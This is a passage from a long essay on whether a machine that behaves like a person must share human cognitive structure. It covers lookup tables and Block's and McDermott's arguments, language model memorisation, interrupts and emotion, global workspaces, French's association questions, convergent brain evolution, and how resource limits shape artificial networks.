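A memory limit alone would allow some strange methods, such as adding by counting up in ones. This needs hardly any memory, but adding twenty ten-digit numbers could require 200 billion steps. Someone counting once a second would take over 6,000 years, while a computer counting a billion times a second would finish in just over three minutes. So whether a deadline rules out a method can depend on how fast the hardware is.

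Searle's room has the same problem with time. In *Buy and Use Thinking Things Through*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (1998) argued that the delay between input and output is part of behaviour, so a reply that takes a thousand years isn't conversation. Searle could not carry out a computer's instructions by hand fast enough to converse. Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci replied that he could keep a fast computer in the room to tell him what to do. Glymour answered that the computer would then be running the program, and that Searle's example would give no reason to think the computer didn't understand.

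Glymour is right that a procedure must also run fast enough, but its speed depends on the hardware as well as the procedure. Someone who knows only that a machine replies within two seconds can't tell whether it has an efficient method or very fast parts.

Large tables are also slow to use. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) argues that Searle's limited mind could not handle an exponentially large table quickly enough to satisfy the person outside. Even Block's tree, which needs only one step down a branch for each remark, can be slow because its branches take up space. Shieber's store is sized to allow one round trip to its edge during the conversation, so fetching a single reply from there would take all 27 seconds.

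### Turning a program into a table

The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives the most detailed analysis of Block's table in *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2013). He assumes that the interrogator can type up to 85 words at a time, nearly all from a list of 10,000 common ones, which allows about 10<sup>367</sup> different remarks on each turn. He estimates that the table would need about 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries for an hour's conversation, far more than the roughly 10<sup>185</sup> Planck volumes in the observable universe.

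The entries would also have to include timing. If the interrogator asks Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 ÷ 203, she should take longer on the division. McDermott's table therefore stores a delay for every character it prints. A program that did the arithmetic her way would produce the delays without storing them.

McDermott says that nobody has found a set of tricks that makes the table much smaller without serious research in artificial intelligence, though people often imagine that a few tricks would make it manageable. In one of his examples, an interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that," and asks for the name later. The pure table needs separate but almost identical branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio, and every other name. A programmer could merge them by adding a slot that holds whatever name the interrogator gives. This removes many branches,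 but the machine now has a working memory, however small, and has begun to process what people tell it.

McDermott then does the reverse, turning a program into a table. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads each remark, consults and updates a store of her beliefs, and replies. Because the test lasts only an hour, the possible remarks are finite, so another program could work out every reply beforehand. This second program would replace "read the remark and think of a reply" with a list of instructions of the form "if the remark is this, print that", and do the same for each later turn. Compilers, the software that prepares programs to run, make small changes of this kind to save time. He proves that enough of these changes turn the model of Aunt Bertha into Block's table.

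He argues that the table is as intelligent as the program was, because the program doesn't stop being intelligent at any particular step. This doesn't follow, since intelligence could be lost gradually. A heap of sand reduced one grain at a time ends up as a single grain, which is not a heap, even though there was no particular grain at which it stopped being one.

The proof is more useful for the question of structure, because the structure plainly disappears while the behaviour stays the same. At the start, the program stores one copy of the fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb and uses it whenever it is relevant. By the end, the store of beliefs is gone and the answer "Herb" is written into a vast number of separate branches. Each step towards the table uses more memory. Reversing the steps would save memory by merging branches that depend on the same fact, so a machine with little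 memory needs something like a store of facts and a way of applying them.

McDermott also shows that a diagram of the tree does not determine how the machine works. About seven kilobytes are enough to label every point in the hour's conversation. The hard part is the rule that takes the machine from one point to the next. A machine that stores this rule case by case is a table, but one that computes it could be almost any program, including the model of Aunt Bertha.

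### The same arithmetic for a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, possible inputs of 100 tokens. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter.

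At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits. Suppose it used them all for a table that listed one next token for each input. A token takes about 16 bits to specify, so the table would have about 200 billion entries, enough for every input of two tokens but not for every input of three.

This overstates the task, because most strings of tokens are gibberish. A hundred tokens are about 75 words, and at Shieber's five bits a word they allow 2<sup>375</sup>, or about 10<sup>113</sup>, plausible inputs. The table would still cover only about the first seven words. The exact capacity of a parameter makes little difference. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own small models, and using that instead of 3.6 shortens the coverage by less than half a word.

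Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on increasingly large datasets. The models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised less about particular examples as they began to generalise. One would expect a system to generalise when it has to handle more than it can store.

The calculation rules out a complete lookup table, but a model could still answer common questions from memory and work out only the rest. Yetman (2025) defends a mixed view of this kind in *Representation in large language models*, arguing that internal representations account for part of what models do. Finding out which answers a model has stored requires experiments on the model itself.

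### Crude rules

All these calculations assume that each input needs its own entry, but a crude rule can cover countless inputs. ELIZA could respond to almost anything with a vague question, and Levesque mentions a baseball fan who says only "I love the Yankees!" Both tricks are so compact that a memory limit can rule out tables without ruling them out. A demanding interrogator can rule them out by asking questions that each need a different answer, such as sums, rather than making small talk.

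Levesque argues that a long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese must be harder to fake than a list of sums. He admits that nobody understands conversation well enough to prove this, but it seems right, if only because the interrogator can ask for sums. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns that observation into a proof. Infinitely many sums can be asked in Chinese, so a finite rulebook that answers them all must contain a general method for arithmetic. A machine that only had to match people could have a limit, since people can't answer them all either, but even the sums a person can do with a pencil are far too many to list in a table.

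The size of the table does not rule out a machine that converses as people do. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson explains that ruling one out would require showing that every program able to pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the test's length, as the table does. Nobody has shown this. A human brain is finite and keeps up conversations for decades, so anyone who thinks that a computer could do what a brain does should expect a compact program to exist.

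### Many compact methods

Even in arithmetic, requiring a method to be compact leaves a wide choice of methods. Levesque's example is a multiplication method that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962. Children learn to multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so 23 × 45 takes four multiplications. The 1962 method takes three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. Subtracting 8 and 15 from 45 leaves 22, and 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. For two thousand-digit numbers, applying the method repeatedly to smaller pieces cuts the number of single-digit multiplications from a million to roughly 57,000. Both methods fit on a page, but people multiplied for thousands of years before anyone found the faster one.

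Compact designs can also differ in whether they reuse one part or contain many copies of it. A person with Book B uses the same small table for every column. An adding circuit in a computer chip has a separate copy of the same few components for each digit. Choi says such a circuit doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need a bigger circuit, while a written method stays the same length. Even if Choi is right, the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of digits, so it easily fits in a real machine.

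Marr, quoted by Yetman, says that even when two systems represent information in the same way, several algorithms may do the same job, and one may be more efficient while another copes better with faults. Which is preferable depends on how scarce memory and time are for the system and how much harm errors do. A machine with 10<sup>20</sup> entries of fast storage might do well to use Book C, but a person with a pencil is better off with Book B.

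## The view that open-ended situations call for a human-like design

Some researchers think that a machine able to cope with open-ended situations would have to share much of the human design. A designer can choose a method for a list of sums in advance because the sums have a fixed form, but nobody could list beforehand everything that might matter on a walk home from work, where a person might meet an old friend, a reversing lorry or a lost child. The researchers' four main arguments concern how a mind switches between goals, how it pools what it knows, which ideas it associates with each other, and how its brain is laid out.

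### Interrupts and emotions

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) answered a critic who complained that computer programs lack emotions and pursue a single goal, while people have many motives at once. Simon began with the limits of attention. He estimated that mental processes affect only about seven familiar items, such as short words, in a tenth of a second, so people do more or less one thing at a time. He doubted that a system could escape this limit by doing many things at once, because parts that depend on one another need a coordinator, which would have to handle tasks in order.

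An agent that does one thing at a time can serve many goals by putting them in a queue. This works if the goals together take up only a small part of the agent's time and each need arises well before it becomes critical, as hunger does. It fails when a danger is sudden, such as a lorry reversing towards the agent. To handle such dangers, the agent must watch for them while doing other things and be able to drop or suspend its current task.

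Simon identified this interrupt system with emotion. A sudden loud noise interrupts what someone is doing, rouses the body and produces a feeling of alarm. His theory also explains why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist who tries to talk keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while an experienced one can ride and talk with few interruptions and less agitation.

Simon was explaining human behaviour and made no claim about what machines need. Sloman and Croucher applied his idea to robots in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), and Sloman later summed up the argument in a newsgroup post, *Emotions* (1990). He assumes that an intelligent agent has many motives that often change, has limited capacity to deal with them, and lives in a complex world that it mostly can't predict. He concludes that the agent needs mechanisms that are incidentally capable of producing emotional states.

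Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, designed a robot to test these ideas. A robot nursemaid looks after robot babies, which can fall into ditches, run out of battery power or start hitting each other when crowded. The nursemaid can't move. It receives reports from simpler robots, the nannies, and sends them orders. One of the episodes they describe goes like this:

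| What happens | What the nursemaid does |
|---|---|
| Area 2 has more than three babies, so fights may break out. A nanny also reports a baby with a low battery. | It deals with the crowding first and orders a nanny to move a baby from area 2 to area 1. |
| While it is planning what to do about the battery, its monitoring reveals that an older baby is missing. | It suspends the battery plan, asks every nanny for a view of its area, and sets itself a reminder to send out a search if the baby doesn't turn up. |
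| It is waiting for news of the missing baby. | It resumes the battery plan. One nanny is to take the baby to the charging point in area 4, and another is to move a different baby out of area 4 to make room. |
| Another baby's battery runs low. | It is busy and takes no notice. |
| There is still no news of the missing baby. | It sends a nanny to search the only section it hasn't been monitoring. |

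A simple rule gives every signal an intensity, and a filter blocks the weak ones. The missing baby interrupts the battery plan because the signal about it is strong enough to get through. The intensity of that signal depends on the baby's age and the time since anyone last reported seeing it. The filter blocks more signals when the nursemaid is doing something urgent and important. It has to be quick, because it exists to save the nursemaid from thinking about every signal, so it sometimes blocks a signal that matters or lets through one that doesn't.

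Nothing in this episode looks much like an emotion. But if the baby stayed missing and the signal grew more intense, the signal would get past the filter every time the nursemaid returned to another plan, and the nursemaid would finish very little. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, describes grief, infatuation and humiliation as states in which people partly lose control of their attention, and adds that only a system able to monitor and direct its own thinking can lose control in this way. The nursemaid has a little of this ability, since it schedules its own planning, so its state would at least crudely resemble worry.

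The best reply comes from Sloman himself, who argues in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004) that the emotional states are only a possible side effect of mechanisms that intelligence requires. He says that the many readers who took the 1981 paper to show that intelligence requires emotions misread it. That paper compares the emotional states to "thrashing", which happens when a computer running several programs spends more time swapping data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Thrashing is possible because the computer can run several programs, which is valuable, but nobody would install a thrashing mechanism to make a computer more useful. Adding memory and processing power reduces thrashing. Similarly, Sloman says that if the intelligent parts of a mind were faster and better informed, cruder mechanisms would not need to override them.

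Despite this reply, the argument for interrupts still holds, at least for agents that can't think fast enough to keep up with events. An agent could avoid deliberation by having a ready-made reaction to everything, as Sloman thinks many insects do. He accepts that such a system could in principle behave like a person, but suspects that its store of reactions would not fit in the physical universe. Shieber found the same problem with stored conversations.

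The argument supports shared structure only at a coarse level. A robot that could cope with the situations a person meets in a day would monitor its surroundings while doing other things, rank its motives, and suspend and resume its plans. That isn't very distinctive, since an ordinary laptop interrupts a running program whenever someone presses a key. The argument also doesn't show that the robot's emotions would match human ones in detail. Sloman wrote in a 1990 post that the full human range, including nausea and being startled, would require a similar physiology or a simulation of one, although a mind with almost no body could be excited about nearing a mathematical discovery.

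### A shared workspace

An interrupt can turn an agent's attention to a new problem, but the agent still has to find the knowledge needed to solve it. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, illustrate this difficulty with Daniel Dennett's story about a robot that has to fetch an object from a room containing a time bomb. The object is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

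The designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of an action before doing anything. The bomb goes off when it has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. A third robot can distinguish relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is also still in the room when the bomb explodes because it is busy listing thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore.

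Fodor thought this problem, which philosophers call the frame problem, affects all our most interesting thinking. Anything a person knows might be relevant to a new problem, and he considered all of it far too much to search. He concluded that cognitive science had no workable model of this kind of thinking.

Shanahan and Baars answer that the trouble with Dennett's robots is that they consider consequences one at a time. Size alone isn't the obstacle, since a program can find an item among a billion sorted entries in about 30 comparisons, each of which halves the number left. Shanahan and Baars propose that the brain avoids one-by-one checking with a global workspace, an idea that Baars developed as a theory of consciousness. Baars (2005) explains in *Global workspace theory of consciousness* that the idea grew out of programs in which specialist processes shared a "blackboard" and together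 solved problems that none could solve alone.

On this theory, many specialist processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete to put their results into the workspace, which broadcasts the winning result to all of them. If Dennett's robot worked this way, its plan to pull the wagon would go out to every specialist. One that tracked which objects were resting on others would produce a warning that the bomb would move too. A specialist in colour would produce nothing, and it would not slow the others down. The warning would then win the competition and go out to all the specialists, including one that could plan to lift the object off the wagon.

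The argument for a human-like design starts from the premise that a new problem may need knowledge of any kind. No single process can examine everything in time, so many specialized processes have to work at once, and they need a common channel to combine their results. The channel must also carry only a little at a time, or the processes might send the agent in several directions at once. Simon's point about coordination supports this last premise. The conclusion is that any system that handles new problems flexibly has such a channel, a workspace of limited capacity.

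An obvious weakness is that other designs might work too. Specialists might send their results directly to whichever others could use them, with no central channel. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It describes an artificial network in which modules compete to broadcast messages to one another. The researchers had to split the network's memory and cut off one part's direct access to the workspace, because without these restrictions training can produce a network that bypasses the broadcast. So a network trained with a shared channel won't necessarily depend on it.

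Language models, which nobody designed around a workspace, provide better evidence for the argument. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that a model could put into words. Their method, the "Jacobian lens", estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the output on average. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) recounts that they found such representations in a band of middle layers, and that these were needed for the model's behaviour and were involved more in flexible than in automatic processing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds that this workspace has limited capacity, that its contents are available throughout the network, and that they enter it either fully or not at all.

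The resemblance to the brain has limits. Neuroscientists think the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop and keep a thought active for a while. A standard transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token, so successive layers take the place of successive moments. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* examined two models that use the same layers repeatedly and found a workspace in both, but how researchers could access it differed between the two.

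These findings make it more likely that flexible systems tend to develop workspaces, but they don't show that flexibility requires one. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learned a human way of organising thought from it. A better test would look for workspaces in flexible systems that had never learned from people, and for equally flexible systems without workspaces.

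Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a general plan of specialists, competition and broadcasting. The specialists could be quite unlike ours. A robot might have one for radar and none for faces, and still have a workspace in the required sense.

### Questions about unconscious associations

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a thorough interrogator could expose any machine that hadn't experienced the world as people do, however intelligent it was.

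French's interrogator prepares by polling people. He asks them to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear and as a name for a glamorous film star. He also asks them to rate dry leaves as hiding places or purses as weapons. Most people have never considered such things, but their answers will tend to agree. The interrogator then asks the person and the machine the same questions, and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the poll is the human.

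French argued that these answers depend on a vast number of unconscious associations. "Flugly" contains "ugly", but it also sounds soft and a bit silly, which suits a teddy bear. People acquire these associations by living with a human body in a human culture. Programmers couldn't write them all down, because there are too many and nobody is aware of most of them. He concluded that only a machine that had lived a life like ours could pass.

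French meant this as a criticism of the test. He imagined an island where people have seen only seagulls fly, and where philosophers decide that something flies only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats would fail. Similarly, a machine could be intelligent and still rate names for teddy bears strangely. French's argument concerns the stricter standard of matching people's answers under expert questioning, so it doesn't show that coping with open-ended situations requires human associations.

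The best reply is that a machine might learn the associations from text. People write about swinging handbags at thieves and hiding in piles of leaves, and they give toys and film stars names with different sorts of sounds. A network trained on enough of this writing could pick up patterns that no programmer could list. French himself suggested in *Science* in 2012 that huge stores of recorded data and better techniques for processing them might make the test worth revisiting.

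People also learn a lot about experiences they have never had. Sloman points out in a 2001 paper that someone blind from birth can understand that colours spread across surfaces, somewhat as textures do, and that readers who have never wanted to kill anyone can follow a murderer's thoughts in a novel. He takes this to mean that artificial agents very unlike us might still communicate richly with us. But French's interrogator asks for more than understanding, since a blind person might understand colour well and still give unusual answers about which two shades of green clash.

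Text may also omit associations that nobody has thought to express. The recent Turing tests provide little evidence on this, because most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk and seldom tried anything like French's questions. The experiments by Rmus and colleagues are more relevant, because their agents could match people's scores but still be distinguished from people by how they did the tasks. That suggests a careful examiner could still find differences, although none of these tasks directly tested whether associations come from text or experience.

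French also proposed questions about timing, which are harder to learn to answer from text. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just read "bread". A standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, so it has no built-in reason to be quicker with "butter" after "bread". It could reproduce the human response time by a different process, calculating a delay from the probability it gave the word and then waiting.

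French's test concerns much finer details of cognitive structure than the arguments about interrupts and workspaces do. To pass it, a machine would need connections between particular ideas with roughly the strengths they have in people. No table could hold answers to all the possible questions, so the machine would have to represent those connections in some reusable form. It would not have to acquire them the way people do, or use the same steps to get from them to an answer.

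### Physical limits on possible brains

Shapiro (2004) argued in *The Mind Incarnate* that philosophers had greatly overestimated how many kinds of brain could produce a mind like ours. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (Mallatt and Feinberg, 2021), Shapiro thinks there are a "handful" of ways to produce a given mental capacity, rather than the hundreds or thousands that defenders of multiple realisation had suggested. He calls this view the mental constraint thesis.

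Shapiro compares brains with tools. A corkscrew can pull, push, suck or twist out a cork, but not much else will work. An oil drill has to cut through rock quickly without wearing out, so drill bits rotate and are made of diamond or hardened metal, and only two types are practical. Shapiro argues that a system with human-like capacities also has a demanding job to do and that physical laws leave few ways of doing it, so the system would resemble a human brain in important respects.

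If this argument is right and few structures can do a given job, unrelated animals should often evolve the same one, whereas they would rarely do so if almost any structure worked. Biologists have found many examples of such convergent evolution. Putnam had already noted how similar octopus and mammal eyes are, and Shapiro points out that many of the similarities prevent spherical aberration, a blurring that affects simple lenses. Insect eyes instead have many small lenses, which give a less sharp picture but a wider view and better detection of movement. Even these eyes have corneas, lenses and light-sensitive cells.

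Brains show some convergence too. Connections between neurons use energy, and computer simulations suggest that grouping neurons into modules, with many connections inside each module and few between them, uses the least. Mallatt and Feinberg find this arrangement in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in cephalopods such as octopuses, three groups whose last common ancestor had no brain. All three also have large brain regions for memory.

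Shapiro left consciousness out of his argument, but Mallatt and Feinberg use these similarities to argue that it evolved separately in the three groups and that few kinds of brain can produce it. Some of their evidence is circular, because they count an animal as conscious partly because its brain contains maps of what it senses, and then list such maps among the features that conscious animals share. The memory regions and modules are more informative, because they aren't part of the definition.

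Birds and mammals offer a closer comparison. Their last common ancestor lived about 350 million years ago and had a much simpler forebrain, but both groups evolved good memories and problem-solving abilities. Mammals have a cortex with six thin layers of cells. In birds, the corresponding cells lie in clusters and thick bands, and the region that does the most to integrate information for high-level thinking is towards the back of the forebrain, not the front as in mammals.

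Whether this supports Shapiro depends on how closely the brains are compared. In a later book, Shapiro and Thomas Polger stress that birds and mammals share a basic circuit with an input neuron, an intermediate neuron and an output neuron. Mallatt and Feinberg answer that this circuit is too simple to explain higher abilities, since lampreys have it too. They find differences between birds and mammals in the more detailed wiring that probably matter, such as a direct route in birds from the input neurons to a region involved in movement. They conclude that there are several ways to build a clever brain, but not very many.

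They also describe animals that solve the same physical problem in different ways. Squid and fish both need fast nerve signals to escape from predators. The squid uses a nerve fibre 1 to 1.5 millimetres wide, while the fish uses one less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, with a fatty coating that speeds up the signal. The same equation describes the signal's speed in both animals, but each achieves that speed by changing different quantities in the equation.

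Bauer (2013) replies differently in *Multiple Realizability, Constraints, and Identity*. He takes the mental constraint thesis to say that the actual laws of physics allow only one way to produce a human-like mind. He argues that even this is compatible with the kind of multiple realisation that matters to whether psychology reduces to a more basic science. If he is right, Shapiro's evidence does not settle that dispute, but it could still matter a great deal to someone building a machine, who needs to know which designs would work.

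Tony Prescott and Stuart Wilson (2023) argue that robots with brain-like designs are a more promising route to human-like cognition than systems such as ChatGPT. They expect that such systems won't come to work like real brains, however large they grow. The University of Sheffield's *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition, unless connected to real world* summarises their reasoning. All vertebrate brains, from fish to humans, consist of subsystems arranged in a similar way, and they developed by controlling bodies in the real world. Systems such as ChatGPT lack both this arrangement and a body.

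Prescott and Wilson's argument implies that a machine would need something like the vertebrate arrangement of subsystems. That is a more specific similarity than Shapiro's evidence from unrelated animals supports, and an octopus manages with a different arrangement. Vertebrates also inherited theirs from a common ancestor, so the fact that they all share it is weak evidence that a mind needs it. Convergence is stronger evidence because each group evolved the solution separately. Prescott and Wilson are asking how a machine could come to think like a brain, so they don't rule out one that behaves like a person but thinks differently.

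This biological evidence is hard to apply to machines mainly because animals share materials as well as problems. All the brains in these comparisons consist of living cells that grow, need food and send fairly slow signals. Some of the constraints come from the task and apply to machines too. A digital camera needs a lens for the same reason an octopus's eye does. Long connections are also a drawback in computer chips, so designers group components and try to keep wires short. But a machine does not need a giant nerve fibre or a fatty coating, because electrical signals in a wire are already millions of times faster than those in a nerve.

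## The view that different limits produce different kinds of mind

Fast wiring frees machines from one limit that shaped animal brains, and they may also be free of limits that shaped human thinking. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths argues that people think as they do largely because they have short lives, one brain each, and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else's head. He expects machines that lack these limits to have "a different flavor of intelligence".

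### Short lives, single brains and slow communication

A person has less than a million hours to learn everything they will ever know. They must learn some things much faster, such as how to recognise a tiger, because they would not survive thousands of encounters with one. People therefore need good assumptions about the world before they have much data. Lifespan also affects how they learn, because the longer someone expects to live, the longer it makes sense to explore before settling on what works.

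Engineers can often just collect more data. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that a person talking non-stop would need over 5,000 years to say that much.

A brain also can't add processors when a problem is hard. Griffiths thinks this is why people break problems into subgoals and reuse partial solutions. A system with enough computing power could plan all the way to its final goal. Go experts have found some of AI systems' moves alien because they couldn't see what immediate goal the moves served.

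The Rubik's cube shows the difference. Every scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but these shortest solutions have little pattern that a person could learn, and finding them takes large tables and a lot of computation. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate stages, such as completing one side.

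Finally, people need language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals because they can't pass knowledge directly from one brain to another. If a tiger destroyed a robot that had been sending its data to other robots, the other robots would still have everything the destroyed one had learned.

Griffiths allows that a machine that faced all three limits might come to resemble people. His example is a space probe that has little power, must act on its own and can exchange only slow, brief messages with Earth. But engineers can usually design a machine that avoids at least one of the limits.

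Language models complicate this argument because, as with workspaces, they may have learned human habits from human text. A model that doesn't need subgoals may still set them because so many of the plans in that text contain them. Griffiths's reasoning applies best to what a system would develop on its own.

### Choosing how much to think

Griffiths and Falk Lieder have developed a more exact way to reason about limits, called resource-rational analysis. It assumes that a mind uses the procedure with the best expected result minus the cost of carrying it out:

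value of a procedure = expected utility of the action it recommends − cost of running it

The classical theory of rational choice evaluates an agent's actions only by their expected utility, regardless of how the agent chose them.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent can take samples, such as memories of similar cases. Each sample independently points to the right option with probability 0.7, and the agent goes with the majority. With three samples, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so accuracy is 0.784.

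| Samples | Accuracy | Value if each sample costs 0.05 | Value if each sample costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | **0.650** | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.787 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.451 | 0.811 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.372 | **0.812** |
| 13 | 0.938 | 0.288 | 0.808 |

At 0.05 a sample, the agent should take one sample and act on it, while at 0.01 it should take eleven. The task is the same, but the two procedures need different internal structure because only the second requires the agent to keep a tally.

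Which procedure is best also depends on which ones are available. An agent could take two samples and draw a third only if they disagree. This is as accurate as always taking three but needs only 2.42 samples on average. With a penalty of 0.05 per sample, its value is 0.663, which is higher than the value of taking a single sample. A researcher who can choose both the penalties and the list of procedures could make many kinds of behaviour look optimal, so the approach is more convincing when one account predicts several kinds of evidence.

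*Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) attempts this for memory. It models people as compressing a sequence into a short program, much as someone might remember "the same four notes twice", while trading accuracy against two cognitive costs. The model accounts for people's mistakes in recalling sequences and for how they continued them. People also slowed down where the model divided a sequence into parts.

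Researchers can test whether a limit causes a feature of thinking by changing the limit and checking whether the feature changes too. They can't easily enlarge a person's memory, but they can change the capacity of an artificial network. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a thesis that studied models with between 1 million and 12 billion parameters, found that a smaller capacity almost always made some aspect of what a model learned more regular. Larger models had room for more variation in how they represented a word in different contexts.

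### Making long connections expensive

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, studied how penalising long connections affects a network. They trained recurrent networks, whose units pass signals back to one another so that activity can persist, and gave each unit a position in three-dimensional space. Training penalised a network for wrong answers and for its connections, with a larger penalty for strong connections between distant units.

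The networks learned simple inference tasks and came to resemble primate cortex in several ways. Their units formed clusters like the modules in animal brains, with short routes between them. Units with similar functions were near each other, and single units responded to mixtures of information. Later work shows that these results depend on the details. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) separated the penalty for distance from the penalty for communication between units, and found that placing a network in space favours clusters with very uneven connection strengths. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) found that the best wiring cost depends on the size of the network.

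These studies suggest that wiring costs can produce brain-like organisation. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (Beyh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also examines what happens without those costs. The researchers trained three types of recurrent network, with 100 networks of each type, on a memory task. Each network had 100 units, which stood for regions of the brain's left hemisphere. It saw a target and then, after delays, three test stimuli, and had to respond only to the one that matched. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

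| Type of network | Accuracy | Training rounds until performance levelled off | Score for predicting brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial limits | 92% | 4,019 | about 0 |
| Input only through "visual" units, output only from "association" units | 74% | 21,150 | about 0 |
| The same, plus a wiring penalty based on real distances in the brain | 76% | 11,729 | 5.54 |

The final column compares the networks' activity with scans of 100 people doing a different memory task. A score of 0 means that a network predicted the scans no better than random patterns would, and 5.54 means about five and a half standard deviations better. So the networks without the brain's limits learned fastest and did the task best, but their activity didn't resemble the brain's at all on this measure. This is what we would expect from Griffiths's argument.

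The researchers supplied the brain's real distances, so they may have built the resemblance in. To test this, they trained 200 more networks with a shuffled layout that kept neighbouring units similar but no longer matched the real brain. These networks scored 3.42 on average, so much of the resemblance came from a general tendency for nearby units to act alike, and the rest came from the actual arrangement. A harder problem is that the networks didn't behave alike, since some were right 92% of the time and others 76%. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would have been a better test of whether the same behaviour can come from different structures.

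Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, come closer to such a comparison. They used measurements of nearly 12,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to build eleven variants of a recurrent network. The variants that used the most mouse data did best on three decision tasks, and the simplest networks stayed near chance on some of them. This conflicts with Beyh and colleagues' result, so whether brain-like limits help or hinder a network probably depends on the task and the training.

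Two of the successful variants differed only in how the wiring penalty measured communication between units. One reached accuracies of 0.917, 0.865 and 0.948 on the three tasks and developed strong clusters. The other reached 0.985, 0.880 and 0.951, but had much weaker clusters and little of the brain's combination of local clustering and short routes. On the last two tasks, the networks performed almost equally well despite their different patterns of connection. Networks that start from the same mouse's brain and are penalised for long connections can therefore still end up organised differently.

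### Making activity expensive

A neuron's firing rate can't be negative, and firing more uses more energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that in simple linear networks these two limits favour units that each respond to only one feature of a task.

To see why, suppose two units must represent an object's height and brightness, which vary independently between −1 and 1. If each unit represents one feature, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero. The units could also mix the features, with one responding to 0.8 × height − 0.6 × brightness and the other to 0.6 × height + 0.8 × brightness. Both of these sums can fall as low as −1.4, so each unit needs a baseline of 1.4. If energy is the average square of a unit's activity and all values of the features are equally likely, the separate units use a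 total energy of 2.67 and the mixed units use 4.59.

Whittington and colleagues then trained networks on data with six independent features. The units separated the features only when the researchers applied all the constraints. With non-linear data, the early layers mixed the features and the later layers separated them. The proofs cover only linear cases, and a correction to the paper added assumptions that one of the theorems needs.

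They also trained a model on a version of a rodent task that involves finding objects in a space. When the objects moved between sessions, the model's units divided into two groups that resembled rodents' grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, and object-vector cells, which fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. Without the ban on negative activity, these groups didn't form. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like patterns shifted towards them. The structure therefore depended on both the task and the limits.

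Many artificial networks prevent negative activity, but engineers seldom penalize a network for being active, so these networks are under less pressure than brains to keep features in separate units. The resulting difference is fine-grained, since the mixed units in the example carry the same information about height and brightness as the separate ones, and simple arithmetic converts either code into the other.

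### Doing two things at once

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and others have studied a limit that comes from how a network learns. Suppose a network learns to name an object's colour and to press a button that matches it. If both tasks use the same internal code for colour, practice at one helps with the other. But if the network has to name the colour of an apple while pressing the button for a banana, red and yellow both enter the shared code and can interfere with each other. Separate codes would prevent the interference, but the network would have to learn about colour twice.

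*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats the choice between shared and separate codes as an optimisation problem whose solution depends on what the environment demands. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same conflict in deep networks, where sharing made learning faster but made doing several tasks at once less accurate.

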